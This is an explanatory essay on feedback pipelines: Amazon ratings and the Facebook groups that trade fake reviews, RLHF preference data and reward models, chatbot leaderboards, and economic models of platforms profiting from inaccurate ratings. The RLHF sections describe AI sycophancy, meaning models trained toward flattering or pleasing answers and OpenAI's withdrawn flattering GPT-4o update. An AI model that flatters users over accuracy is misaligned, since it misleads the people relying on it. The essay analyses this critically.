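# When the operator of an AI feedback pipeline has incentives that diverge from its stated quality goals

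## What is a feedback pipeline, and what does it mean for its operator's incentives to diverge?

A feedback pipeline is the series of steps between a person making a judgement and somebody using it. For example, a shopper gives a blender four stars, or a paid worker reads two answers from a chatbot and marks one as better. In both cases, the pipeline's operator collects the judgements, discards those that look worthless, combines the rest into a number, and either displays the number or trains a machine with it. The people who make the judgements are the raters, who may be customers, users, voters on a public website or hired annotators.

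Operators usually announce what their feedback is for. Amazon, for instance, wants its star ratings to "honestly reflect what customers think about a product". An operator's incentives diverge from a stated quality goal like that one when it could change the pipeline in a way that earns it more and makes the result less accurate. (They also diverge when it leaves a known improvement undone because the improvement would cost more than it brings in.)

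An operator with such an incentive may choose not to act on it because of scruples, fear of regulators or concern for its long-term profits. It may also act on the incentive without lowering the quality of the result. That the incentive exists, that it changed what the operator did, and that the change lowered quality must therefore each be proved separately. People often treat evidence for one of these as proof of the next.

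### A star rating, step by step

Amazon first decides who may rate. Its *Community Guidelines* allow ratings only from customers who have spent at least $50 on the site by credit or debit card in the past twelve months. That presumably keeps out many throwaway accounts, along with some honest occasional buyers.

The operator then decides what the question covers. Amazon disallows reviews that deal only with the seller, the delivery, the packaging or the item's condition on arrival, and sends those complaints to other channels. This is reasonable, since a late parcel does little to help the next shopper judge the blender. But the rule also affects the record. If one jug in twenty arrives cracked, Amazon doesn't allow a review that discusses only the crack.

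Filtering comes next. According to Amazon's *Behind the scenes*, the company uses machine learning and human investigators to analyse every review before it appears, and only Amazon can suppress a review once it is up. The software draws on private data such as sign-in activity and links between accounts. Amazon argues that critics misjudge which reviews are fake because they lack these data. That may well be right, but without the data outsiders also can't easily check the filter.

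Amazon also weights the ratings behind the headline number. It gives more weight to recent ratings and to those from verified buyers, but it doesn't disclose the weights, which can change the result quite a bit. Suppose a blender has 100 old ratings averaging 4.6 and, after the manufacturer switches to a cheaper motor, 20 new ones averaging 3.0. The simple average is 4.3, but if each new rating counts three times, the average is 4.0. Amazon also chooses what appears around the number, including an AI-written summary, badges for verified purchases, and the options for sorting reviews.

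### A comparison of two chatbot answers, step by step

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned to continue text. Labs turn that program into a useful assistant partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and the lab trains the model towards the kind they prefer. The records of these comparisons are called preference data. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls collecting this data one of the most opaque parts of the process, so the best way to study it is through a dataset whose makers published their rules.

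*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes such a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, with 40,476 comparisons. NVIDIA took prompts from collections of real chatbot conversations and had two models from a pool of 17 answer each one. More than 6,400 annotators judged the answers. Two outside vendors supplied and managed them: the data company Scale AI for general, science and coding questions, and Translated for other languages. Each annotator chose a score from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero, or marked that neither answer was valid.

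Three to five people scored each pair of answers. NVIDIA dropped a pair if anyone had marked both answers invalid. For the remaining pairs, it kept the three scores that agreed most. If those were more than two points apart, it dropped the pair; if not, it recorded their rounded average. For example, if five annotators give +2, +2, +1, −1 and −3, the rule keeps the first three, averages them to 1.67 and records a 2, which means "the second answer is better". The final score doesn't show that two of the five annotators preferred the first answer.

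Wang and colleagues report agreement between annotators of 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and they credit this partly to filtering, alongside strict recruitment and quality control. The figure therefore describes the labels kept after filtering, not how much 6,400 people agree about chatbot answers. They also found that Scale AI's annotators gave mostly strong verdicts while Translated's gave more cautious ones. The vendors may train people differently, or the multilingual prompts may have been easier and the answers closer, and Wang and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

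The next step turns comparisons into scores. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each item a score $s$ and sets the chance that item $i$ beats item $j$ at

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(s_i - s_j))}$$

If one answer scores 2 and the other 1, raters pick the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same 73%, because only the difference counts. A high score therefore means only that raters would tend to pick an answer over the alternatives, even if it isn't good or correct.

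A reward model is a language model that the lab has altered to output one such score for any answer. Training adjusts it to assign high probability to the choices raters made. The penalty for each comparison is $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked the 73% answer and 1.31 if the rater picked the other one. Lambert notes that most labs reduce each comparison to "chosen" and "rejected" and discard how strongly the rater felt.

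The formula also implicitly determines whose preferences win. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer brief answers and 40 prefer long ones. The fitted scores put brief answers ahead by about 0.41, and a chatbot trained hard enough on those scores will be brief with everybody. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likens this to a hidden social welfare function, a rule for weighing people's interests that nobody openly chose. This rule can also give raters a reason to misreport their preferences.

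With the reward model in hand, the lab has the chatbot write answers, scores them, and nudges it towards whatever scored well. The reward model is rarely the only signal. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which the company wrote after withdrawing an overly flattering update to its GPT-4o model, mentions correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, and traces a model's behaviour to the set of signals "and their relative weighting". A made-up case shows how much the weights can do:

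| | Accuracy signal | User-approval signal | Total at 80/20 | Total at 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt answer | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Pleasing answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

At 80/20 training favours the blunt answer, and at 50/50 the pleasing one, though no rater has changed their mind about anything.

Before release, OpenAI runs its own tests, lets staff experts try the model, and gives it to a small share of users while watching thumbs-up ratings and usage patterns. Then it decides whether to launch. (Labs also use AI models as judges in place of people. Lambert writes that nobody outside knows the exact mix, though the leading labs still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.)

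### Who holds which role

Public leaderboards are another kind of feedback pipeline, and the best known is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking. LMArena's open-source ranking code fits the same Bradley-Terry formula, except that $s$ now applies to a whole model instead of a single answer.

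| Role | Marketplace | Inside an AI lab | AI leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater | Customers | Paid annotators, users, AI judges | Visitors who vote |
| Rated party | Sellers and their products | The lab's own model | Models from many labs |
| Operator | The marketplace | The lab, partly through vendors | The leaderboard company |
| Reader of the result | Shoppers | The training process and the staff who decide on launch | Users, buyers, the press, the labs |
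| Who pays the operator | Sellers, by commission | Users and business customers | Labs and other firms that buy evaluations |

The middle column is unusual because the lab collects feedback on its own product, decides what counts, and keeps the results to itself. Some of this is harmless, because a lab that misleads itself ends up with a worse model. It has good reason, for example, to want accurate data on whether the code its model writes runs. Problems arise when pleasing a user today doesn't serve the user's interests, since the lab may earn more by pleasing them.

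Feedback inside a lab also changes the product it measures. A wrong star rating for a blender misleads some shoppers but doesn't change the blender. Training a chatbot on preference data with a systematic error builds that error into the chatbot, so it reaches everyone who uses it, including people who never saw a rating. Leaderboard votes can have some of the same effect, since Arena shares conversation data with model makers and lets labs test unreleased versions under codenames.

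### Where distortion comes from

A feedback pipeline can produce bad results without anybody at the operator wanting it to, because raters make mistakes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference labels as judgements that people make under instructions and time pressure, and says a rater may reward a confident answer that is wrong. Lambert adds that raters tend to favour long answers and answers that flatter the reader or share the reader's opinions (sycophancy), and that their instructions often fail to cover these biases.

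Outsiders also manipulate. Sellers buy five-star reviews, and Amazon counts more than 250 million suspected fakes that it stopped in 2023.

Marketplace operators also have their own interests. They typically take a commission on each sale, so they earn money from a bad seller with a good rating. *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard* (Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin, 2025) shows in a theoretical model that this incentive alone could produce rating inflation, meaning ratings that rise or bunch near the top with no matching rise in quality. It also lists explanations from earlier research that don't require a self-interested platform, including fake reviews, buyers and sellers returning each other's favours, and self-selection among the people who choose to rate. Uniformly high ratings could come from the operator's incentive or from any of these other causes.

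An operator's interests can distort feedback through tolerance, design or selection, and each leaves different evidence. Tolerance means the operator sees bad data and does little about it, as when a marketplace underfunds its fraud team. Someone with access to the raw records could find the bad ones. Design means the rules, scales or weights make the typical result flattering. Every record may be genuine, so an investigator has to examine the rules instead. Selection means the operator measures honestly but shows only the good results, as when a lab tests ten versions of a model and publishes the best score. That score is accurate, so an outsider could detect the selection only from a list of the other nine versions.

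All three can also happen for innocent reasons. Fraud teams miss things, NVIDIA had a sensible reason to drop labels that disagreed and disclosed that it did so, and companies don't usually publish every draft.

### Telling an incentive from a mistake

Forensic economics is the search for behaviour that people would prefer to hide. Dartmouth's *Eric Zitzewitz* (2013), a short profile of an economist in the field, sets out its main methods. The first is to find a second measurement of the same thing from someone who doesn't share the incentive. The second is to check whether the gap between the two measurements grows where the incentive to misreport is stronger, since there is no particular reason to expect that pattern from mistakes. The third is to rule out innocent explanations, especially the operator's own. For example, Zitzewitz and Jonathan Reuter found that personal finance magazines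 were more likely to recommend mutual funds that advertised with them, even after accounting for the funds' past returns and expenses.

Ski resorts' snow reports are a clear example of diverging incentives. Zinman and Zitzewitz (2016), in *Wintertime for Deceptive Advertising?*, found that resorts reported more snowfall than government figures showed. The gap was wider at weekends, when a good report brings in more skiers. A badly placed gauge wouldn't explain that difference, since snowfall doesn't depend on the day of the week. The gap was also wider at resorts with expert terrain and at those offering no money-back guarantee. In the working-paper version, Zinman and Zitzewitz (2012) found that the exaggeration fell sharply once a phone app made it easy for skiers to share conditions from the slopes.

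The evidence is stronger still when the incentive changes while someone is measuring. The credit-rating agency S&P began charging bond issuers for their ratings in July 1974, four years after its rival Moody's. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared S&P's ratings with Moody's ratings of the same bonds. S&P had been stricter, but the difference disappeared after the switch. Its ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, and only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating. This is strong evidence that charging issuers changed how S&P rated bonds.

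The ratings did not necessarily get worse. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) covers the same change and finds that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to agencies paid by investors. If that is right, S&P's higher ratings were better informed. Similarly, finding that an AI lab's feedback had shifted to favour its revenue wouldn't by itself show that the chatbot had got worse.

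The test is harder to run on chatbots, because nothing measures their quality the way a snow gauge measures snowfall. It also can't show that an operator is innocent where the incentive is equally strong everywhere, because it depends on comparing stronger and weaker incentives. A commercial incentive can shape a model even when every engineer means well, as when a lab tries a hundred small changes and keeps those that raise usage. An investigator could still check whether the lab fixes mistakes that cost it money faster than mistakes that make it look good. If the mistakes are honest, it should fix both about equally quickly.

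## When does a platform gain from inaccurate ratings?

A marketplace can collect commission from bad sellers only while buyers still trust its ratings. Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin modeled how a profit-seeking platform would trade off that commission against buyers' trust.

### Good sellers, bad sellers and a label

In the model, good sellers deliver and bad sellers don't. The platform matches each visitor with one seller at random and shows the visitor that seller's label, "good" or "bad". A good seller gets the good label with probability α (the true-positive rate), and a bad seller gets it with probability β (the false-positive rate). Perfect labels have α = 1 and β = 0.

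When a good seller makes a sale, the buyer and seller each gain r, which is less than 1. When a bad seller makes a sale, the seller gains 1 and the buyer loses 1. The platform takes a commission c either way, leaving a good seller with r − c and a bad seller with 1 − c. Cheating therefore earns more per sale, and only the labels can make honesty worthwhile. Buyers know α, β and ξ, the share of sellers who are good, but not whether a given seller is good. Sellers gradually copy whichever type earns more.

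Now take a visitor who sees a bad label. In a share (1 − α)ξ of all visits, this is a good seller with the wrong label. In a share (1 − β)(1 − ξ), it is a bad seller with the right one. Buying gains r from the good seller and loses 1 to the bad one, so the visitor is indifferent when

$$r(1-\alpha)\,\xi = (1-\beta)(1-\xi)$$

Solving for ξ gives

$$\xi^* = \frac{1-\beta}{r(1-\alpha)+(1-\beta)}$$

The market tends towards this share. If more sellers than that are good, visitors buy from everyone, whatever their label, and bad sellers multiply because they earn more. If fewer are good, visitors buy only from sellers with a good label. Good sellers then earn α(r − c) per visit and bad sellers earn β(1 − c), so good sellers multiply as long as α(r − c) > β(1 − c). If that condition fails, bad sellers multiply until even a good label isn't worth trusting, and sales stop.

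At ξ*, visitors always buy under a good label, and the model has them toss a coin under a bad one. A good seller therefore makes a sale with probability (1 + α)/2 and a bad seller with probability (1 + β)/2. If accuracy costs nothing, the platform's profit per visit is simply its commission revenue:

$$\Pi = c\left[\frac{1+\alpha}{2}\,\xi^* + \frac{1+\beta}{2}\,(1-\xi^*)\right]$$

A higher α raises revenue because there are more good sellers and each sells more often. A higher β pulls in two directions: it drives out some good sellers, but it also helps every bad seller make sales. With the coin toss, the extra sales win. Here is what happens with r = 0.85, c = 0.72 and α = 0.9:

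| β | Good sellers | Sales per 100 visits | Platform revenue per visit | Buyer's average gain per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.4% | 91.5 | 0.6591 | 0.690 |
| 0.3 | 89.2% | 91.8 | 0.6606 | 0.650 |
| Above 0.42 | Market fails | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Raising β from 0.1 to 0.3 replaces about 2 good sellers in 100 with bad ones, who sell less often, so the platform loses 0.9 sales per 100 visits. But it also makes all the bad sellers more likely to make a sale, which adds 1.1 sales per 100 visits.

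The platform gains 0.2% and buyers lose 6%. Raising β to the limit would earn the platform only 0.4% more than at 0.1, and just past the limit it would earn nothing. A platform unsure of the limit would have little reason to go near it. Recognising good sellers is worth far more. Raising α from 0.9 to 0.95 with β at 0.1 increases revenue by 4.4%.

Even the small gain from a higher β depends on buyers tossing a coin. When they do so with β at 0.1, bad sellers earn 0.154 per visit and good sellers earn 0.124, so some sellers would turn bad. The share of good sellers would fall just below ξ*, and buyers would refuse sellers with bad labels. Good sellers would then earn more than bad ones, and their share would rise again. Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin acknowledge in their supplement that the share moves up and down like this in a market with a finite number of sellers, and that the platform's incentives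 may then differ from the main result.

Sales can instead fall as β rises if buyers accept a bad label just often enough for good and bad sellers to earn the same, which would keep the mix of sellers steady. As β rises from 0.1 to 0.3, that acceptance rate drops from 37% to 18%, and sales per 100 visits drop from 89.4 to 86.5. Sales fall for any r and c that keep the market going, provided α is below 1, because both the share of good sellers and every seller's chance of a sale go down. So the model is weak evidence that platforms gain by labeling more bad sellers as good. Its conclusion that trust collapses at the limit doesn't depend on the coin toss.

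### When accuracy costs money

If accuracy were free, the platform would set α = 1. Revenue would then be the same for every β below the limit, and perfect labels would be as profitable as any others.

Accuracy usually costs money, so Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin also give the platform a free, crude label (α = 0.6 and β = 0.4 in their calculations) and charge it for anything better. With a fixed commission, the most profitable choice often has both α and β above those values. They describe this as paying to make good and bad sellers harder to tell apart. That seems a little strong, since the platform is paying for the higher α. Under their cost formula, a given α costs less when β is higher, at least around the free label, so letting more bad sellers through is partly a way of saving money.

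The result often reverses when the platform can choose its commission. A high commission earns more per sale but cuts into good sellers' thinner margins, so they need more accurate labels to stay in the market. With r = 0.85 and α = 0.9, the highest β that the market can sustain falls from 0.65 at a commission of 0.45 to 0.42 at 0.72 and 0.23 at 0.80. In the numerical results, a platform free to set its fee usually takes more than 80% of a good seller's gain and, over a wide range of r, pays for labels that are better on both counts. Buyers benefit and sellers lose. A dominant marketplace could therefore have more accurate ratings than one that competition keeps to a modest fee.

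### Steering buyers towards what pays

Ratings are only one way to influence what people buy. *Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?* (Hagiu and Jullien, 2007) models an intermediary that knows which of two stores each shopper would prefer and decides how often to send shoppers to the other one first. Its examples include supermarkets that put milk at the back and magazines that bury the table of contents among the advertisements.

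Suppose every shopper gets 0.8 from visiting store A and 0.2 from visiting store B, but can't tell them apart beforehand. Each visit also takes effort, which differs between shoppers and is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the population. The intermediary earns 1 per visit to A and 3 per visit to B. If it sends everyone to A first, 80% of people use it, a quarter of them go on to B, and it earns 1.4 per person in the population. If it sends half of them to B first, only 60% of people use it, but two thirds of those end up visiting both stores, and it earns 1.8. Inaccurate directions are more profitable here because the intermediary earns so much more from B. If it earned only 0.5 per visit to B, accurate directions would be more profitable (0.9 against 0.8).

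The published article, *Why do intermediaries divert search?* (2011), gives influencing stores' prices as a second motive. An intermediary can push a store to charge less by sending it more shoppers who are only mildly interested in its products. The lower price partly makes up for what shoppers lose by being diverted.

An intermediary may also own one of the sellers. The European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own comparison-shopping site. *A Model of Biased Intermediation* (de Cornière and Taylor, 2019) shows that the harm from such favouritism depends on how sellers compete. It distinguishes conflict, where a seller treats customers better mainly by accepting a lower margin, from congruence, where better treatment and higher margins go together.

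Price competition is the standard case in which an intermediary's interests conflict with accurate advice. Suppose two sellers with no production costs would each charge $10 if the advice were honest. Half the buyers rely on the intermediary, which wrongly sends 30% of those buyers to its own seller. If buyers lose up to $10 from a badly matched product, then in the model the favoured seller charges $11 and its rival charges $9. The misdirected buyers pay more for a product that suits them less.

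Free websites funded by advertising are a case of congruence. A site with more visitors earns more from each improvement, so being favoured gives it a reason to invest in quality. If quality costs little enough and a poor match does little harm, users can be better off overall. De Cornière and Taylor also find that trying to remedy bias by forcing the intermediary to recommend both sellers equally often leaves consumers worse off, because each seller is guaranteed half of the advised customers and competes less for the rest.

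A firm can gain from inaccurate recommendations even when buyers aren't gullible. In *Inflated Recommendations*, Peitz and Sobolev (2025) study a firm that knows which customers its product suits. Suppose the product costs $75 to supply. Picky buyers value it at $110 if it suits them and $30 if it doesn't, with even odds, and they can't tell in advance. Flexible buyers value it at $90 regardless. If the firm charges everyone $90 and recommends the product honestly, a picky buyer who follows the recommendation gains $20. The firm can therefore also recommend it to a third of the picky buyers it doesn't suit, and make $15 on each extra sale, without driving picky buyers away. They now have a three in four chance of a good match, so they expect a value of exactly $90 and still buy, though a quarter of them get something worth only $30 to them.

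The firm gains from this as long as picky buyers aren't too large a share of the market. Peitz and Sobolev find that banning such recommendations works when there are few picky buyers. When there are somewhat more, a ban can backfire because the seller may charge picky buyers $110 and push flexible buyers into a less convenient sales channel.

### When fake reviews carry information

A platform also decides how hard to fight sellers who post fake praise. Dellarocas (2006), in *Strategic Manipulation of Internet Opinion Forums*, shows that fake praise makes ratings more informative if better firms post more of it, and less informative if worse firms do.

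Suppose two products deserve 4.0 and 3.0 stars. If fake reviews raise the better product's rating by 0.5 and the worse one's by 0.1, the gap grows from 1.0 to 1.4 and buyers can tell the products apart more easily. If the boosts are reversed, the gap shrinks to 0.6. Which happens depends on whether an extra fake review, after its cost, is worth more to the better seller or the worse one.

Firms don't necessarily like having to manipulate reviews. Dellarocas describes a "rat race" in which each firm pays for fake reviews because buyers would otherwise underrate it. In a broad class of cases, every firm would be better off if manipulation were impossible, provided honest reviews are precise enough. He also finds that as the volume of reviews grows, firms have more to gain from good filters than consumers do. If he's right, honest and dishonest sellers alike might welcome a marketplace that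 cracked down on every seller's fake reviews at once.

Theorists disagree about which firms fake more. *Promotional Chat on the Internet* (Mayzlin, 2006) studies a similar one-off choice and concludes that inferior firms promote themselves more. *Controlling Fake Reviews* (Yasui, 2021) follows a seller over time and concludes that, at any given rating, a better seller fakes more because it has more to gain from a good reputation. In this model, a seller fakes most when its rating is low, because sellers often buy fake reviews by refunding the reviewer's purchase, and the refund costs more when a strong reputation has pushed up the price.

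The benefit Yasui finds goes only to buyers who know how sellers behave and can correct for it. Credulous buyers take the boosted rating at face value and overestimate the product. Strict filtering generally protects them, but it can make the rating less informative for sophisticated buyers. A regulator who cares mostly about credulous buyers would still want strict filtering.

Some evidence supports the pessimists. *Fraud detection in online consumer reviews* (Hu, Liu and Sambamurthy, 2010) found, using data from Amazon and Barnes & Noble, that manipulation seemed to decrease as quality rose, which is Dellarocas's harmful case. Yasui's model is a reason to be cautious about such findings. If a researcher uses customer ratings to measure quality, good products with temporarily poor ratings will look like bad products, and the measured relationship between quality and manipulation can be the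 reverse of the true one.

### What decides the matter

How the operator earns its money affects both the strength and the direction of the bias. In a second paper, *Strategic Search Diversion, Product Affiliation and Platform Competition* (2013), Hagiu and Jullien find that platforms which charge users for access have weaker incentives to misdirect them. But subscriptions don't remove the problem. Gambato and Sandrini (2023) model a streaming service that sells bundles of content and pays royalties according to what people watch. When the content differs in quality, and royalties can therefore differ too, the service always steers viewers towards the content that costs it least. An investigator should therefore ask what the operator earns or saves from each choice a user might make, not only whether it takes commission.

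A platform's gain also depends on how quickly users notice the inaccuracy. In the example with stores A and B, suppose the intermediary promises honest directions, 80% of people believe it, and it secretly sends half of them to B first. It earns 2.3 per person until they find out, compared with 1.8 afterwards and 1.4 if it had kept its word. Hagiu and Jullien show that if users can never observe the quality of the directions but know the operator's incentives, they won't believe any promise of directions better than a coin toss. An operator in that position would gain from committing itself publicly, for example by letting someone else check the directions.

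De Cornière and Taylor reach a similar conclusion about disclosure. When users believe the advice is unbiased, the intermediary in their model favours its own seller as much as it can. Telling users how biased it is reduces the bias where sellers compete on price, but doesn't eliminate it, because slightly biased advice is still better than none. Where sellers compete on quality, disclosure may change nothing. Real users probably learn more slowly than the ones in these models, because buying a bad blender teaches them something about the seller but very little about the platform's β.

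Users who notice the inaccuracy also need an alternative before they can leave. These models mostly have a single intermediary, so the alternative is often to buy nothing or to choose without its help. In Hagiu and Jullien's model, diversion is most profitable when most people don't much mind an extra visit, since few of them give up, and least profitable when many are already close to giving up. A rival that directed users accurately would presumably bring more people close to giving up on the first platform, although the rival would have the same incentive to divert them once they arrived.

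Finally, the operator has to gain more from accuracy than it spends on it. In Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin's market with r = 0.85, c = 0.72 and α = 0.9, cutting β from 0.3 to 0.1 is worth about 0.041 per visit to buyers. If buyers toss a coin to decide whether to buy when they see a bad label, the platform loses 0.0015 per visit and would refuse the change even if it were free. If they buy just often enough to keep the mix of sellers steady, the platform gains 0.021, about half of what buyers gain. In both cases, the platform wouldn't fund a fraud team that achieved this cut for 0.03 per visit, though buyers would gain by paying for one.

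## What do fake reviews do on Amazon, and would Amazon gain by removing them?

Theorists disagree about whether good or bad sellers buy more fake reviews, and researchers can rarely settle the question with data because a well-made fake looks like any other review. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) avoided this problem by finding the private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers buy reviews, recording the products promoted there, and tracking those products on Amazon.

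### How a seller buys five stars

According to He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio's longer 2021 draft, anyone could find the groups by searching Facebook for "Amazon Review". On an average day in 2020 there were about 23 of them, with around 16,000 members each, though some people belonged to several.

A seller posts a photo of the product, and an interested member messages the seller. The seller replies with search terms instead of a link, which Amazon's software might detect. The member uses them to find the product on Amazon and buys it at full price. The buyer is supposed to wait ten days and then post a five-star review, preferably a long one with photos. The seller then refunds the price through PayPal. For about 15% of products, the seller also paid a commission, averaging $6.24.

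Because the reviewer actually buys the product, Amazon labels the review a verified purchase and gives it extra weight, which helps the seller. Amazon also earns its usual commission on the sale.

Suppose a product sells for $25 and costs $15 to make, and Amazon takes 8%. A fake review costs the seller the $15 product plus about $4.40 in commission, PayPal fees and refunded sales tax. Each extra genuine sale earns $8, so the review pays for itself after 2.4 sales. If a better version costs $20 to make and sells for the same price, the review costs about $24.40, each sale earns $3, and the seller needs 8.1 sales. So a seller with a shoddy product can profit from a fake review that would lose money for a rival with a better one. Posting a fake negative review of a competitor's product is less attractive, because the seller has to buy the product at full price and the customers who are put off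 may buy from somebody else.

### The effect on ratings and sales

Research assistants working for He and colleagues identified about 1,500 products whose sellers sought fake reviews between October 2019 and June 2020. Most were neither brand new nor badly rated. They averaged 4.4 stars when the assistants first saw them promoted, the median product had 45 reviews, and only 94 sought fake reviews in their first month on Amazon. Earlier fake-review campaigns that the assistants didn't observe may have raised some of those ratings.

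After a fake review campaign began, the average rating in a week's new reviews rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars, the number of new reviews nearly doubled, and sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20. The ratings began to fall again after two weeks, while the sales increase lasted at least several weeks. But sellers also tended to cut prices and advertise more at the same time, and to start campaigns after sales had been falling, so the fake reviews can't explain the whole increase in sales.

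Amazon unintentionally created a better test in mid-March 2020, when it briefly deleted far more reviews than normal, without its usual delay. Sherry He's 2023 dissertation, *Essays on Platform Policies, Ratings and Innovation*, reports that Amazon eventually deleted 43% of the reviews on products that sought fakes, compared with 23% on similar products. The deleted reviews had stayed up for more than 100 days on average, with a median of 53 days, while the median Facebook campaign lasted only six days.

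Sellers who had just started a campaign sought fake reviews but got little benefit from them. In the version of the study in He's dissertation, she and her co-authors used 78 of these sellers' products as a control group and compared them with 1,412 products whose campaigns began at other times. They matched products by age, ratings and number of reviews to make the groups more alike, which left 48 control products and 987 others. They then measured how sales changed in each group after the first Facebook post, and took the difference between the two changes. Both groups had tried to buy reviews, and their prices and advertising changed in similar ways, so the remaining difference should come from the reviews.

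He and colleagues measured sales by Amazon's sales rank, in which the best seller is number 1. A typical product ranked 10,000th rose to about 8,400th with fake reviews and would have slipped to about 12,200th without them. The dissertation gives this difference as a 31% lower rank number (the 2021 draft gave 45.5%, apparently because of an error in converting from logarithms). When they reran the analysis as if the purge had happened four weeks earlier or later, the difference between the groups disappeared, as it should if the purge caused it.

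I would trust the direction of this result more than its exact size, if only because 48 products is a small control group.

The pandemic began to shut down much of the United States at the same time, in mid-March 2020. The comparison removes weekly changes that affected all products equally, but it would not remove a shock that hit the control products harder.

### Good products or bad ones?

Sales fell again once sellers stopped recruiting reviewers. *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio) shows that the average weekly rating also fell, from 4.4 stars to 4.1 within eight weeks. The share of one-star reviews rose by 70%, according to the dissertation.

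Part of that rise is automatic, since real complaints make up a larger share of reviews when the fake praise stops. But ratings also fell below where they had been when the campaigns began, and the end of the fake reviews wouldn't explain that by itself. Among products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days, more than a fifth of new reviews gave one star two months after the campaign. This is evidence against the idea that sellers of good new products use fake reviews to get noticed.

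*Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2024) estimated the products' quality more directly. When a reviewer had given five stars to several products that bought fakes, the study discarded those reviews. It defined quality as the chance that a genuine reviewer gives five stars, and put it at 41% for products that bought fakes and 64% for honest ones. If some of the discarded reviews were genuine, 41% is too low, but the gap is wide. The study also calculated that most sellers who bought fakes would recover the cost of the first one within a few quarters, while only about half of honest products would do so within two years if they bought one. On Amazon, then, the evidence favours Mayzlin's prediction that inferior firms promote themselves more.

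Paid reviews don't always work this way. Li, Tadelis and Zhou (2020), as summarised by Gandhi and colleagues, found that on the Chinese marketplace Taobao it was the better sellers who chose to pay for reviews, and that this made the market more efficient. The likely reason is that reviewers normally get the reward whatever they write, so the seller of a bad blender would be paying people to complain about it. In the Facebook groups, sellers refund only buyers who leave five-star reviews, which removes that deterrent.

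### What shoppers lose

Fake reviews change shoppers' choices in two ways. The misinformation effect occurs when shoppers believe false ratings, and the mistrust effect occurs when they suspect that ratings may be false.

Suppose two products each have 100 reviews, 80 of them positive. One seller is honest. The other bought 38 of the positive reviews, so only 42 of its 62 genuine reviewers, or 68%, were happy. A shopper who can't tell them apart, and thinks there is a 40% chance that either seller cheated in this way, expects a quality of

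$$0.4 \times 68\% + 0.6 \times 80\% \approx 75\%$$

for both. The shopper overrates the dishonest product by 7 points and underrates the honest one by 5. Gandhi and colleagues' model works along these lines, but also takes account of the number of reviews and of how quality varies across products.

Akesson, Hahn and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*, measured the misinformation effect by asking 10,000 people in the United Kingdom to shop on an imitation of Amazon and choose among five products at the same price, one of them inferior. Fake reviews led more people to choose the inferior product, at a cost of about 12 cents for each dollar spent. That figure isn't an estimate of the average loss on the real Amazon, where many products have no fake reviews and honest sellers can respond by cutting prices.

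To measure mistrust, Gandhi and colleagues showed 401 people real Amazon product pages with altered ratings and asked how likely each product's seller was to have bought fake reviews. The average answer was 42% for products whose sellers had and 39% for products whose sellers hadn't. In a follow-up with 100 people, reading the reviews didn't help. Those who opened them gave averages of 35.2% and 34.8%, respectively.

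The survey itself had an incentive problem. Someone who answered 40% earned 40 cents if the product had bought fakes and 60 cents if it hadn't. A person who believed 40% could expect 52 cents from answering honestly, but 60 cents from answering zero. Anyone who noticed this had a reason to give a more extreme answer than they believed. When Gandhi and colleagues asked what share of Amazon products had bought fakes, with no payment attached, the average answer was 31%. Their simulations use the higher figures from the paid task and so may overstate mistrust.

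They combined these beliefs with weekly sales, prices, ratings and search positions for 3,832 products, and estimated how shoppers weigh price against expected quality. (A 1% rise in expected quality increases sales by about 1.5%.) They then simulated the same markets with and without fakes, and with and without mistrust, letting sellers change their prices each time. The results, in millions of dollars, were:

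| Simulated market | Platform revenue | Shoppers' welfare | Profits of sellers who buy fakes | Profits of honest sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fakes, full trust | 18.77 | 158.85 | 13.51 | 86.70 |
| Fakes, full trust | 18.90 | 157.59 | 17.60 | 83.94 |
| No fakes, mistrust | 18.44 | 159.09 | 13.04 | 85.19 |
| Fakes and mistrust (today's market) | 18.59 | 157.77 | 17.26 | 82.43 |

Fake reviews cost shoppers about $1.3 million if they trust the ratings. Mistrusting the ratings, by itself, leaves shoppers slightly better off, because sellers who can't stand out through their ratings have to compete harder on price. Honest sellers lose money as a result.

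### What Amazon would gain or lose

The simulated platform takes 10% of all sales. If it removed every fake review but shoppers stayed as suspicious as before, its revenue would fall about 0.8%, from $18.59 million to $18.44 million. Sellers who had bought fakes would lose $6.1 million in sales, and honest sellers would gain only $4.7 million of that. If removing the fakes also restored shoppers' full trust in reviews, the platform's revenue would instead rise about 1%, to $18.77 million.

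The platform therefore gains from removing fakes only if shoppers notice. If revenue rises in proportion to trust, the platform breaks even once shoppers' suspicion has fallen by about 45%. If trust took a year to return and then came back all at once, the platform would need roughly another ten months to recover what it had lost.

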